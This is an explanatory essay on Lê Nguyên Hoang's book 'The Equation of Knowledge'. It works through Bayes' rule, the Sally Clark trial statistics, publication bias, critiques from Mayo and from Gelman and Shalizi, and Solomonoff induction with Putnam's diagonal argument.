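# Lê Nguyên Hoang's "The Equation of Knowledge": Bayes' rule as a complete theory of rational belief

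## The book, its claim and its reception

*The Equation of Knowledge* is a book by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang about Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory that determines how much evidence should raise or lower confidence in a theory. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, and Pierre-Simon Laplace developed it into a practical tool some decades later. Doctors use it to interpret test results, and engineers use it to filter spam. Hoang argues that it is the correct theory of rational belief in general, for physics and jury trials alike, and that learning in brains and machines approximates it. The philosophical part of his claim is an older view called Bayesianism, which holds that rational belief comes in degrees that obey the laws of probability and change by Bayes' rule.

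### Hoang and his book

By his own account, Hoang studied engineering at the École Polytechnique, took a doctorate in applied mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal and then did a postdoc at MIT. From 2016 he worked as a science communicator at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He had launched Science4All in April 2012 as a website meant for researchers to explain their work. Few of the friends who promised articles wrote any, so he wrote many himself. The project grew into a French-language YouTube channel with more than 220,000 subscribers, according to Polytechnique Insights. He later worked on the safety of AI systems. He also presents *Axiome*, a podcast on mathematics and philosophy, with Thibaut Giraud, who runs the philosophy channel Monsieur Phi.

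Hoang's doctorate was in Bayesian game theory, the study of players who hold private information and form probabilities about everyone else's. He summarised one result in a reply to a reader under *The Equation of Knowledge*, the post in which he presented the book on the discussion forum LessWrong. Players who reason by Bayes' rule in a repeated game end up in a stable equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best reply given that player's beliefs, even if they only ever learn their own payoffs.

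Hoang knew Bayes' rule professionally before he came to think of it as a philosophy. In the book's opening chapter, he traces the change to a puzzle that a student gave him after a lecture in Montreal. The student asked how likely it is that a man with two children, at least one of them a son, has two sons. Hoang answered correctly, but he got it wrong when the student changed the condition to at least one son born on a Tuesday. He worked out the answer later that day but thought little more about it until early 2016, when he looked into the old dispute between statisticians who treat probabilities as long-run frequencies and those who treat them as degrees of belief. By the end of that year he was writing the book.

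EDP Sciences published the book in French in 2018 as *La formule du savoir*, with a subtitle about a unified philosophy of knowledge founded on Bayes' theorem. CRC Press published the English edition, subtitled *From Bayes' Rule to a Unified Philosophy of Science*, on 19 June 2020. Hoang covered the same material for a larger audience in a YouTube series, *Le bayésianisme : une philosophie universelle du savoir* ("Bayesianism: a universal philosophy of knowledge"), which ran from 2019 to 2022.

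### The rule

Bayes' rule relates four quantities. Write T for a theory and D for some data. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The prior, P(T), is the credence that T has before anyone takes the data into account. The likelihood, P(D | T), is the probability that T gives to the data that were in fact observed; the vertical bar reads "given". The posterior, P(T | D), is the credence that T has once the data are in. The rule is then

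P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

or in words: the posterior equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the total probability of the data. That total is a sum over all the theories under consideration. For each theory, multiply its prior by its likelihood, and add up the results.

Suppose that one of two theories, A and B, must be true, and that each has a prior of 0.5. The data have a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability gives 0.4 and 0.1, and dividing these by their sum, 0.5, gives posteriors of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If the priors are instead 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, the same data give products of 0.08 and 0.18, which sum to 0.26, so the posteriors are about 0.31 and 0.69. The evidence roughly triples the probability of A in this second case, but B remains more probable.

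A catalogue summary of the book makes the same point without numbers. A traveller reaches a small town's taxi rank just as someone else takes the only car. The right conclusion depends on what the traveller already believed. A traveller who doubted that the town had any taxis can take heart, since it evidently has some and another may come, while one who knew that it had only a few should conclude that one of them has just left.

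Further evidence goes through the same formula, with the old posterior as the new prior. Stan Lipovetsky's review in *Technometrics* (2021) gives this version of the rule, which updates belief in a theory already judged on data D when new evidence arrives. Under Bayes' rule, shared evidence tends to bring people's beliefs closer together, but not always immediately. Suppose there are second and third observations, independent of the first and with the same likelihoods. The person who started at 0.1 for A moves from 0.31 to 0.64 and then to 0.88, while the person who started at 0.5 moves from 0.8 to 0.94 and then to 0.98. Their disagreement grows from 0.40 to 0.49 after the first observation, then shrinks.

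The answer to the student's puzzle depends on the likelihoods. If boys and girls are equally common and births fall evenly across the week, the prior probabilities are 1/4 for two boys, 1/2 for one boy and one girl, and 1/4 for two girls. The fact that there is at least one boy rules out two girls and has probability 1 in the other two cases, so the posterior for two boys is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. The Tuesday version changes the likelihoods. A family with one boy has a boy born on a Tuesday with probability 1/7. A family with two boys has two chances, so the probability is 1 − (6/7)², or 13/49, nearly twice as high. Multiplying by the priors gives 14/196 for the mixed family and 13/196 for two boys. The posterior for two boys therefore rises from 1/3 to 13/27, or about 0.48, even though the day of birth looks irrelevant.

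Even this answer depends on how the father came to give the information. If he picks one of his children at random and mentions its sex and day of birth, then a father of two boys will mention a Tuesday boy with probability 1/7 and a father of one boy with probability 1/14, and the answer is exactly 1/2. Bayes' rule handles both versions, but whoever uses it first has to determine which one fits the conversation.

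Hoang stresses that Bayes' rule is hard to understand. "I still do not understand Bayes' rule", he writes in the first chapter, arguing that anyone who did would have seen at once why the detail about Tuesday mattered.

### The claim

Statisticians of every school accept Bayes' theorem, which can be proved in one line. Hoang defends a norm that people ought to hold credences in theories, that these ought to obey the laws of probability, and that someone who learns D ought to adopt P(T | D) as their new credence in T. The last step goes beyond the mathematics. As the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967, the theorem only connects probabilities that a person holds at one time. The claim that the person should move from P(T) to P(T | D) after learning D is an additional principle that needs its own argument.

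In the LessWrong post, Hoang proposes that people stop asking "is T true?" and ask instead "how credible is T?", or even how far to trust T's predictions. He thinks this change alone would improve many debates. A theory's credibility depends on its rivals as well as the data, because every rival contributes to the total probability of the data, the denominator in Bayes' rule. A theory therefore loses credence only when its rivals, taken together, predicted the data better. Hoang concludes that nobody can assess a theory in isolation, since its credence is always relative to a set of alternatives.

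To describe the scope of Bayesianism, Hoang uses "unified" in both subtitles and "universal" in the title of the video series. The French publisher goes further in its description of the book, which the Geneva school reading list *Bibliographie «Esprit critique»* reproduces. The publisher presents Bayesianism as the right philosophy of knowledge, in opposition to the usual descriptions of scientific method, and says it can boast of being "universelle et complète" (universal and complete), especially when combined with the theory of algorithms.

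Bayes' rule turns priors and likelihoods into posteriors, but it does not supply the priors, the list of theories, or the probabilities that each theory gives to the data. A person with absurd priors can apply the rule flawlessly and end up with absurd beliefs. Any claim to completeness therefore depends on what Hoang adds to the rule, and the plan of the book follows from that.

Hoang calls strict obedience to the laws of probability "pure Bayesianism". The part of the book with that name runs to 128 pages in the English edition and leads up to Solomonoff induction, a scheme that considers every theory a computer could run. In the next 117 pages, on applied Bayesianism, he looks for the rule in other fields, including privacy, economics, Darwinian evolution and the analysis of uncontrolled data. He admits that no brain or machine has the computing power that pure Bayesianism requires, so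 the 126 pages on "pragmatic Bayesianism" cover ways to approximate the rule with limited time and memory, including evidence that brains do something similar. In the 61-page last part, "Beyond Bayesianism", he argues that theories are mostly tools for predicting data, past and future, recounts how he came to his own convictions, and ends in moral philosophy with a theory of how to act on uncertain beliefs. Much of the book is for general readers, who can skip the harder mathematics.

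### Reviewers and readers

David Aldous (2020), a probabilist who had retired from Berkeley after 39 years, reviewed the book for the Mathematical Association of America a month after it came out. He liked the style, which reminded him of listening to an inspiring lecturer, but was much less impressed by the substance. He thought that 22 chapters of roughly ten two-page sections each left room for only a superficial treatment of any topic, and he doubted that readers would retain much. He admired a clear one-page account of a technique for finding topics in texts, but would rather have seen it on Wikipedia. He found many of the connections to Bayes strained and wrote that some sentences had "elusive significance". He also saw little connection between the book and the daily work of statisticians.

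These are complaints about execution, and Aldous does not argue that Bayesianism is false, but two of them bear on the thesis. A book that promises a unified philosophy depends on its connections, so a strained connection is a gap in the argument. Aldous does not discuss the connections one by one, but the chapter on evolution illustrates the problem. Hoang starts from a resemblance between Bayes' rule and the equations that biologists use for competing populations. In both, the competitors that do better increase their share multiplicatively. The resemblance is mathematically real, but it does not imply that natural selection is a kind of reasoning, or that the spread of an idea among scientists measures its credibility. Hoang himself uses the comparison partly to work out when a scientific consensus deserves trust. The complaint about statisticians is more serious. If Bayes' rule is the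 whole of rational belief, then people who draw conclusions from data for a living should be its best examples, and the book should have a lot to tell them about their work.

Aldous ended by recommending the book to the one student in a basic statistics course who comes to office hours to ask about the philosophy of science. He did not think it would help someone completely new to probability. The publisher's page quotes his praise and recommendation. The quotation starts after the paragraph in which he calls the treatment superficial, and an ellipsis replaces his remark about strained connections.

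Statistics journals also published reviews of the book. The publisher quotes a favourable but mostly descriptive passage from Lipovetsky's review. In it, he calls the epigraphs fascinating, mentions the versions of Bayes' formula written in emoji, and describes the intended readers as students, professionals and anyone curious about modern ideas in science and their Bayesian interpretation. Simon French (2021) reviewed the book for the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, in its series on statistics in society.

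The endorsements on the publisher's page are warmer but deserve less weight. Gilles Dowek, a computer scientist, praises Hoang's "new tone" in his foreword to the book. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, who predicts that readers will remember it as one of the books that helped melt the "iceberg" of scientists' neglect of epistemology, co-wrote a later book with Hoang, *Le fabuleux chantier*. Clément Hongler, who calls it a remarkable piece of work, teaches at EPFL, where Hoang worked.

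One reader wrote under Hoang's LessWrong post that the French edition had changed their way of thinking more than a textbook would have, and had led them to a master's degree in machine learning. They were glad to have read it before the forum's far longer canon of essays on rationality. This is weak evidence about readers in general, since it comes from one enthusiast on a site where Bayesianism is close to a shared philosophy, but it is consistent with Aldous's guess about who would benefit from the book.

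Teachers have also recommended the work. The Geneva list suggests both the book and the Science4All channel to people who teach critical thinking. Its compiler comments personally on nearly every other book but gives only the publisher's description of Hoang's, so the phrase "universal and complete" there is advertising copy. At the University of Ottawa, Vincent Martin-Schreiber (2024), in *Le bayésianisme*, proposed Bayesianism as an epistemology for nursing and referred the audience to Hoang's videos. His main example was the advice on how babies should sleep. In the 1970s, French doctors began putting infants to sleep on their stomachs instead of their backs, partly because premature babies breathed better that way. Sudden infant deaths rose from 28.3 to 102.8 per 100,000 live births between 1975 and 1991, and in the 1990s the advice returned to sleeping on the back.

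A small mistake in the same talk supports Hoang's warning about how easy it is to get the rule wrong. To decide whether the day calls for a sweatshirt, Martin-Schreiber starts from a credence of 0.5 that it is cold and supposes that 70% of people wear one when it is. He sees from the window that 80% of passers-by are wearing one, uses that figure as the probability of the evidence, and concludes that it is probably cold. But 0.7 times 0.5, divided by 0.8, is about 0.44, so by his numbers the sweatshirts make cold weather slightly less likely. He used the share of passers-by wearing sweatshirts where the formula requires the probability of seeing what he saw. To calculate that probability, he would need to know how many people wear sweatshirts on a warm day, a figure the example doesn't include.

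## Updating beliefs by comparing rival theories

Martin-Schreiber's sweatshirt calculation went wrong because it left out how many people wear a sweatshirt on a warm day. That omission is harder to make with the odds version of Bayes' rule, which compares two theories directly:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The total probability of the data cancels because it is the same for both theories. A person using this version lists the rival theories, sets prior odds between them, asks how probable each one made the data, and multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those probabilities. Suppose cold and warm days are equally common, and 70% of people wear a sweatshirt on a cold day and 20% on a warm one. Seeing one passer-by in a sweatshirt then changes the odds from even to 3.5 to 1 in favour of cold, a probability of about 78%.

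A second passer-by in a sweatshirt multiplies the odds by 3.5 again only if the two people dressed independently. If they are both wearing the kit of the same team, the second sighting barely changes the odds. Each update depends on how probable the new data are given the theory and everything already observed.

A theory loses credence only when its rivals, on average, predicted the data better. This is because P(D) is the average of all the theories' likelihoods, weighted by their priors, so if one theory's likelihood is below P(D), its rivals' average likelihood must be above it. *The Equation of Knowledge* compares theories to gamblers who bet on what the data will be.

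Suppose three theories have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and assign the data probabilities of 1%, 2% and 0.1%. The first theory's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.45 because the second predicted the data better. If nobody had thought of the second theory, the first would have had a prior of 0.71, and the same data would have raised it to 0.96. The data were improbable under all three theories, but that alone doesn't count against any of them.

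### The Sally Clark case

One of the book's examples is the trial of Sally Clark, an English solicitor. Her son Christopher died suddenly in 1996, aged 11 weeks, and his brother Harry died about a year later, aged 8 weeks. In 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two deaths from sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death) in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. A first appeal failed in 2000. The Court of Appeal cleared her in 2003, mainly because the jury had never heard microbiological evidence that later came to light.

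Meadow's figure came from a study of about 470,000 births, which put the risk of SIDS at 1 in 8,543 for families with none of three risk factors: a smoker in the household, no wage earner, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. Squaring that risk gives about 1 in 73 million, but squaring is valid only if a first death leaves the next child's risk unchanged. The statistician Philip Dawid called this assumption extreme and unreasonable in *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, prepared for Clark's appeal. Siblings share genes and a home, so one death makes it more likely that a hidden risk factor is present that would also endanger the second child.

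The philosopher Neven Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, defended Meadow on this point. He cited several studies that found no increased risk for later siblings, and argued that bereaved parents take extra care. He calculated that even if the risk were four times higher, the chance of two SIDS deaths in such a family would still be only 1 in 18 million. More recent evidence favours Dawid. Garstang, Campbell and Cohen (2020), in *Recurrent sudden unexpected death in infancy*, followed 6,608 British babies born after a sudden infant death in the family and found a rate of sudden death ten times the national rate. But many of these parents smoked or shared a bed with the baby in dangerous ways, so the tenfold figure probably overstates the correction for a family like Clark's.

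Dawid thought a different mistake was far more important. The death of two babies in one family is extremely improbable whatever the cause, so the rarity of double SIDS is informative only when compared with the rarity of double murder. He asked the court to imagine 150 million families like the Clarks, of which 30 lose two babies to SIDS and 10 to murder. Clark's family is one of those 40, so the odds are 3 to 1 for SIDS. If the medical findings are five times as probable under murder as under SIDS, the odds become 5 to 3 for murder. Dawid stressed that he had made up all these numbers to show the method.

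Others tried to find real ones. Helen Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, started from the mathematician Ray Hill's estimate that siblings of SIDS victims are 10 to 22 times more likely than average to die the same way, from which she got a chance of about 1 in 130,000 for double SIDS. For double murder she took a tenth of the recorded rate of single infant murders, or about 1 in 217,000, which she thought was too high. She concluded that the probability of innocence was more than two thirds, but she had rounded 1 in 130,000 to 1 in 100,000, and without the rounding it is 63%. Hill later lowered his estimate to between 5 and 10 times, according to the Folbigg Inquiry's *Recurrence* (2019), a review of this research for an Australian inquiry into another mother's convictions. With that range, Joyce's formula gives a probability of innocence between 39% and 56%.

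Sesardic reached the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that some deaths recorded as SIDS are undetected murders. Without such errors, a single SIDS death would be 16.4 times as probable as a single murder, but if 10% of SIDS diagnoses are wrong, the ratio falls to 5.6. He then assumed that SIDS deaths in a family are independent, and that a parent who has got away with one murder has a 10% chance of killing the next child. This made double murder 25 times as probable as double SIDS before any evidence specific to the case. His result depends heavily on the last two assumptions. If one SIDS death makes a second four times as likely, and the chance of a repeated murder is Hill's 0.78%, which Sesardic considered too low, double SIDS becomes twice as probable as double murder.

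In a 2005 study of British families who had already lost a baby, Robert Carpenter and colleagues classed 80–90% of second deaths as natural. Two years later, Christopher Bacon and Edmund Hey re-examined the deaths that Carpenter's team had called natural. According to the Folbigg Inquiry, they judged 43% probably natural, 13% probably unnatural and 43% impossible to determine. Garstang and colleagues attributed 4 of the 29 later deaths in their study to homicide. These studies suggest that most repeat deaths are natural, but their figures are not pure prior odds, because investigators used the evidence in each case to classify it.

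Bayes' rule shows why 1 in 73 million is not the probability that Clark was innocent, but it cannot determine which of these inputs is right. The list of theories should also have included other natural causes, and the possibility that one death was natural and the other was not. Joyce noted that nobody at the trial had claimed that Christopher died of SIDS, since the original autopsy found signs of a respiratory infection.

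### Hoang's model of published results

Hoang applies the same reasoning to scientific papers in Science4All's *What Makes a Published Result Believable?*, a post on his own blog. He calls it a toy model. Let T be the theory under test, for instance that a drug has no effect, and suppose that journals publish only statistically significant evidence against T. The odds that a published rejection of T is correct are then

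validity = (power × prior odds) / (threshold × publication bias)

The prior odds are the odds that T is false before the study. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if T were true, is below a threshold of 5%. The threshold is meant to be the probability of a significant result if T is true, while power is the probability of one if T is false. Publication bias, which Hoang calls "clickbait", is how much more likely a significant result is to be published if T is true than if T is false. He expects it to be greater than 1, because journals like surprising results, and rejecting a theory that seemed true is more surprising.

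The statistician Valen Johnson estimated the ratio of power to threshold at between 4 and 6 for a 5% threshold, and about 14 for a 1% threshold. Hoang cuts these to roughly 3 and 7 to allow for faulty instruments and biased analysis. He thinks prior odds of 1 to 10 are plausible for drug trials. With those odds and a ratio of 7, the validity before publication bias is odds of 0.7, or a probability of about 41%. An illustrative publication bias of 2 lowers the odds to 0.35, or a probability of about 26%.

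Hoang writes that the figure before publication bias would be "much smaller than 1", but 0.7 is only moderately smaller. He then concludes that the overwhelming majority of published results are probably wrong. For nine in ten to be wrong in this example, publication bias would have to be about 6, and he gives no measurement of it. It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that most such results are wrong, especially at the usual 5% threshold, where the same prior odds give odds of 0.3, or a probability of 23%, before any publication bias. A paper that is probably wrong can still be informative. In the example with a bias of 2, it raises the credence that T is false from 9% to 26%.

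Hoang thinks the prior usually matters more than the significance threshold, and parapsychology is his main example. Researchers who test whether people can sense the future often follow good method, running double-blind randomised trials and calculating p-values. Hoang distrusts their results because precognition was so improbable to begin with. If the prior odds are one in a million, a significant result at the 1% threshold raises them to seven in a million. He explains the reaction to the apparent discovery of faster-than-light neutrinos in the same way. Particle physicists use a threshold of about one in ten million, but an experimental error was far more likely than that, and the prior odds against the discovery were enormous.

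Because research explores uncertain territory, Hoang wants journals to favour results that justifiably change what readers believe, or better still, what they do, rather than publish only results that are likely to be true. Someone who puts the probability of nuclear war this century at 10⁻¹⁵ might read a study and raise it to 10⁻³. That reader would still think the war unlikely, but the study would have been worth publishing. This policy is reasonable for readers who discount surprising papers as Bayes' rule requires, but it would mislead anyone who treats publication as a mark of truth. Hoang therefore wants a clearer distinction between interesting findings and what scientists actually believe.

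### P-values, falsification and model checking

A p-value describes how well one hypothesis predicted the data. It uses no prior and does not depend on what any rival predicted. As *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* points out, a researcher can reject a hypothesis because the data were improbable under it, even if they were just as improbable under the alternative. In that case the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should not change.

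Hoang also sees a tension between Bayes' rule and the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute theories but never establish them. In Bayesian terms, data strictly refute a theory only when the theory gives them a probability of zero. This almost never occurs in practice, because an instrument may always be faulty. The physicists who continued to believe relativity after the neutrino result reasoned well by Bayesian standards, even though they broke a simple rule of falsification. A theory can also gain credence by surviving a test, if its rivals would probably have failed.

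The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends a more sophisticated successor to Popper's view. Her central idea is that a claim is supported when it passes a test that would probably have exposed its flaws if it had any. Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019) discuss this idea in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*. On this view, probabilities describe how reliably a method catches errors rather than measuring belief in hypotheses. Mayo accepts that a high prior for "no effect" will block a bad inference, as in Hoang's treatment of parapsychology. But according to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she objects that the prior does not show what the researchers did wrong. They may have run many tests and reported only the one that worked. Someone who tests 20 true hypotheses at the 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

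A Bayesian can reply that how researchers selected a result is part of the data. If they ran 20 tests and would have reported any success, the probability of seeing at least one when every null hypothesis is true is 64%, so a likelihood ratio based on that figure will be weak. The Tuesday boy puzzle also depended on how the information was selected. The same review also distinguishes what to believe from what the data support. Bayes' rule makes this distinction too, since the likelihood ratio measures the evidence from an experiment whatever the prior. A Bayesian can therefore criticise a badly run parapsychology experiment without mentioning how improbable precognition is.

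That answer resolves only part of the disagreement. Suppose someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails. If they planned to toss it 12 times, the p-value for a fair coin against one biased towards heads is 7.3%. If they planned to stop at the third tail, it is 3.3%, which is significant. Under Bayes' rule the plan makes no difference, because it changes the likelihood of every theory about the coin by the same factor. Mayo rejects the principle behind this, since a researcher who can choose when to stop has more ways to find a false effect. Bayesians reply that the coin landed the same way in both cases. Mayo is assessing how reliable the procedure is, while Bayesians are assessing what to believe about the coin.

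Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, make an objection that is harder for Hoang to accommodate, because they use Bayesian methods themselves. They argue that Bayes' rule can only shift credence among the models already on the list, and that in social science all of those models are false. Suppose one theory gives a coin a 90% chance of heads and another gives it 60%, with even prior odds. After 100 tosses with 30 heads, the second theory's posterior falls short of 1 by only about 10⁻³⁷. Yet it predicted 60 heads, twice as many as there were. Anyone who compared the predictions with the result would see at once that both theories were wrong.

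Gelman and Shalizi found such a failure in their own field. In a study of American voting, Gelman and his colleagues began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others but income had the same effect everywhere. Plots showed that its predictions did not fit the survey data, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They then found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election this model also failed, and they had to expand it. They used Bayesian inference to fit each model, but they never calculated the probability that any of them was true.

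One Bayesian reply is to reserve some credence for "none of the above", but this option makes no definite prediction, so it has no clear likelihood. Hoang admits in the Science4All post that the negation of a theory often predicts very little. His more ambitious reply is pure Bayesianism, which includes every computable theory from the start. That would greatly reduce the danger of leaving out a good theory, but nobody can carry out the calculation. A working scientist has a short list of theories and needs some way to notice that all of them are bad. A Bayesian can describe a failed check as a hint that some unlisted theory would predict better, and can compare the new theory with the old ones once someone has thought of it, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine when or where to look for it.

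### Evolution and scientific consensus

The book's connection between Bayes' rule and evolution is exact in a simple case, although Aldous found many of the book's connections to Bayes strained. Biologists describe competing types in a population with the replicator equation. Each type's share in the next generation is its current share times its fitness (its rate of reproduction), divided by the average fitness. Two types with equal shares and fitnesses of 2 and 1 will have shares of 2/3 and 1/3 in the next generation. Likewise, two theories with equal priors and likelihoods in the ratio of 2 to 1 will have posteriors of 2/3 and 1/3. After ten such rounds, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in both cases.

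Evolution also has mutation, which adds new types to the population. Bayes' rule has no equivalent of mutation, which is roughly what Gelman and Shalizi were doing when they revised their voting model.

Hoang uses the resemblance to argue that scientific consensus often deserves much more credence than any single paper or scientist. If theories gain supporters in proportion to how well they predict the data, the share of scientists who accept a theory will behave like a Bayesian credence. He adds the condition that the community must receive plenty of data that could change its members' minds. A simpler reason to agree with him, which doesn't depend on biology, is that a consensus can draw on many studies, while a paper usually reports one.

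But the equation holds no matter why a type spreads. Suppose theory A predicts each new set of data twice as well as theory B, while B's supporters train three times as many students. In each round, the ratio of A's supporters to B's is multiplied by 2/3. If the theories start with equal support, A has only 12% of the supporters after five rounds, although a Bayesian who started with even odds would give it a probability of 97%. Funding and prestige could have the same effect, as could the publication bias in Hoang's model. Scientists also copy one another, so a single experiment can win supporters several times, whereas a Bayesian counts it once. Agreement among experts is therefore better evidence when they reached their views independently, and in fields where theories lose supporters when their predictions fail.

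## Choosing starting beliefs: Solomonoff induction and Ockham's razor

The Bayesian who ended up 97% confident in theory A had started with even odds, which did not come from Bayes' rule. Someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against A would have reached only 3% confidence on the same data. A complete theory of rational belief must also include a way to choose starting beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this the problem of the priors. In its example, researchers see 100 ravens, all of them black. Most people would then be more confident that the next raven will be black, but the laws of probability don't require it. If someone draws five black balls from a bag of ten black and ten white ones without putting any back, the probability that the next ball is black drops from 1/2 to 1/3. A person who thought of ravens in this way would lose confidence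 with every black one and still obey Bayes' rule. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, so they cannot call this person irrational. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, usually that people spread their credence evenly over the possibilities unless they have a reason not to.

### Why Hoang thinks priors are unavoidable

Hoang welcomes priors, and he titled one chapter of the French edition "Gloire aux préjugés" ("Glory to prejudices"). Priors bring earlier knowledge into the calculation, which is why a well-run parapsychology experiment leaves him unconvinced. He connects this reasoning with Carl Sagan's slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, an idea Laplace analysed mathematically in 1814.

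Hoang also argues that people who refuse to state a prior rely on one anyway. His main evidence in *The Equation of Knowledge* is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when an analyst splits the data into groups. Suppose 59 of 100 patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 80 of 100 who didn't take it. Of the treated patients, 80 were severely ill, compared with 20 of the untreated ones. The treated patients did worse overall but better within each group. Among the severely ill, 50% recovered with the drug and 40% without it, and among the mildly ill, 95% and 90%. The drug helps if doctors gave it mainly to sicker patients, but it harms if both groups were equally healthy at the start and the drug made many patients severely ill. The data are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to bring in some belief about what caused what.

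This example shows that data aren't enough without outside assumptions, but not that those assumptions must assign a probability to every theory. A statistician who rejects priors can still state a causal assumption and defend it. The example also doesn't help anyone choose between priors. If today's prior is yesterday's posterior, it depends on an earlier prior, so there must be a first prior that isn't a posterior.

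Spreading credence evenly is the obvious way to begin, but there is often more than one way to do it. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) consider two people who both try to be unbiased about 1,000 draws from an urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. One gives equal credence to every possible number of black draws, from 0 to 1,000. The other gives equal credence to every possible sequence of colours. After ten black draws in a row, the first person thinks the next will be black with probability 11/12. The second cannot learn from the draws and still thinks the probability is 1/2, as they would even after 999 black draws.

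### Building Solomonoff induction

Hoang solves this problem with a scheme that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A theory must assign a probability to every possible set of data, because otherwise it has no likelihood for Bayes' rule to use. Solomonoff also required that a computer be able to calculate these probabilities. Hoang writes that the rest of the scheme more or less follows from this.

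The data are a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode anything from raven sightings to photographs. A theory is a program that reads the string so far and outputs a probability for the next bit. Its prior weight is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the same predictions, so each extra bit halves the weight. This shortest length is called Kolmogorov complexity. It is low for a thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print, and high for a thousand random digits, which a program can print only by containing them. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, because 2⁻ⁿ is the probability that n coin tosses spell out a given n-bit program, and no series of tosses can begin with two different programs.

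To predict the next bit, the scheme takes a weighted average of all the programs' predictions. When the bit arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that bit, then rescales the results.

Suppose a string has contained only 1s so far, and there are three theories about it. "Each bit is a fair coin toss" takes 5 bits to program, "always 1" takes 8, and "always 1 until position 982,093, then 0" takes 28, since an arbitrary number of that size needs about 20 bits. The coin theory starts out 8 times as credible as "always 1", but each 1 halves this advantage, so after ten of them the odds are 128 to 1 in favour of "always 1". The theory with the late change has predicted every bit as well as "always 1" has, so the odds between them stay at their prior value of about a million to 1 in favour of "always 1". The confidence that the 1s will continue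 past that position therefore comes from the prior alone.

The list already contains every computable theory, so a scientist who thinks of a new one does not have to invent a prior for it. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the theory's length already determines its prior weight, and the old evidence counts as if the scientist had considered the theory from the start. A theory that merely has the old data written into it must be about as long as the data, so its prior is low and it gains little from fitting them.

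### The guarantee

Solomonoff's scheme comes with a strong guarantee about its predictions. A standard way to score a prediction is by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to what happened. A prediction of 100% for the right bit costs nothing, 50% costs 1 bit, and 10% costs about 3.3 bits. Now suppose that the process behind the data has a 100-bit program. The probability that the scheme gives to any string is a sum over all programs, and one term in that sum is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the true program gives. The other terms cannot be negative, so

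scheme's probability ≥ 2⁻¹⁰⁰ × true program's probability

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

scheme's total loss ≤ true program's total loss + 100 bits

The scheme loses at most 100 bits more than someone who knew the true process from the beginning, however long the string. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.0001 bits each. Rathmanner and Hutter give another version of the bound for processes that involve no chance. In that case, the probabilities that the scheme assigns to wrong bits add up to at most about 69 over all time.

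The bound limits the total excess loss but not when it occurs. It is also weak for complicated processes, since a million-bit program allows a million bits of excess loss. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the bound often exaggerates the difficulty. If a string repeats one image that takes a million bits to describe, nearly all the loss comes the first time the image appears. After that, a short instruction to copy the image is enough.

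### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A translator is a program that lets one language run programs written in another, so switching languages lengthens any theory by at most the length of the translator. If the translators between two languages are 100 bits long, the switch can change a theory's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, in either direction. The odds between two theories can shift by up to the square of that factor if one theory gains weight and the other loses it.

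Enough evidence can overcome even this. If one theory correctly predicts every bit with certainty and another gives each bit 50%, a hundred observations cancel a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. But evidence cannot favor one theory over another while both make the same predictions. In a language with a very short command for "1 until position 982,093, then 0", that theory could start out more credible than "always 1", and observing 1s before that position would not change the odds between them.

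Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any string, however complicated, some language makes it trivially simple. They call such languages unnatural, because a designer would have to build the string into them. They propose that a language is natural if it has a short translator into some agreed reference language. They admit that nobody has agreed on one, and that looking for the most natural reference would be circular. They think the choice of language matters little in practice. This is plausible for long strings of data and familiar languages, but any dependence on the choice undercuts their description of the prior as completely objective. Choosing a language means choosing a prior, though from a narrower range than subjective Bayesians allow.

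The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg is less forgiving, and stresses in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that two versions of the scheme can predict differently even though translators exist between them. If some computable process generates the data, both versions will almost certainly converge on its probabilities, but for any two versions there are strings on which their predictions never converge.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

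More fundamentally, no computer can run the scheme. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Suppose that a program could eventually learn every computable pattern. We could then use it to build an endless string, one bit at a time. If the program gives a probability above 50% that the next bit is 1, we make that bit 0; otherwise we make it 1. The string is computable, since anyone with the program can generate it, yet the program gives each bit a probability of at most 50%. It therefore loses at least 1 bit on every prediction and never learns the pattern. So no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

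Solomonoff's scheme learns every computable pattern, so it cannot be computable. If its list of theories contains only computable ones, the scheme itself is not on the list.

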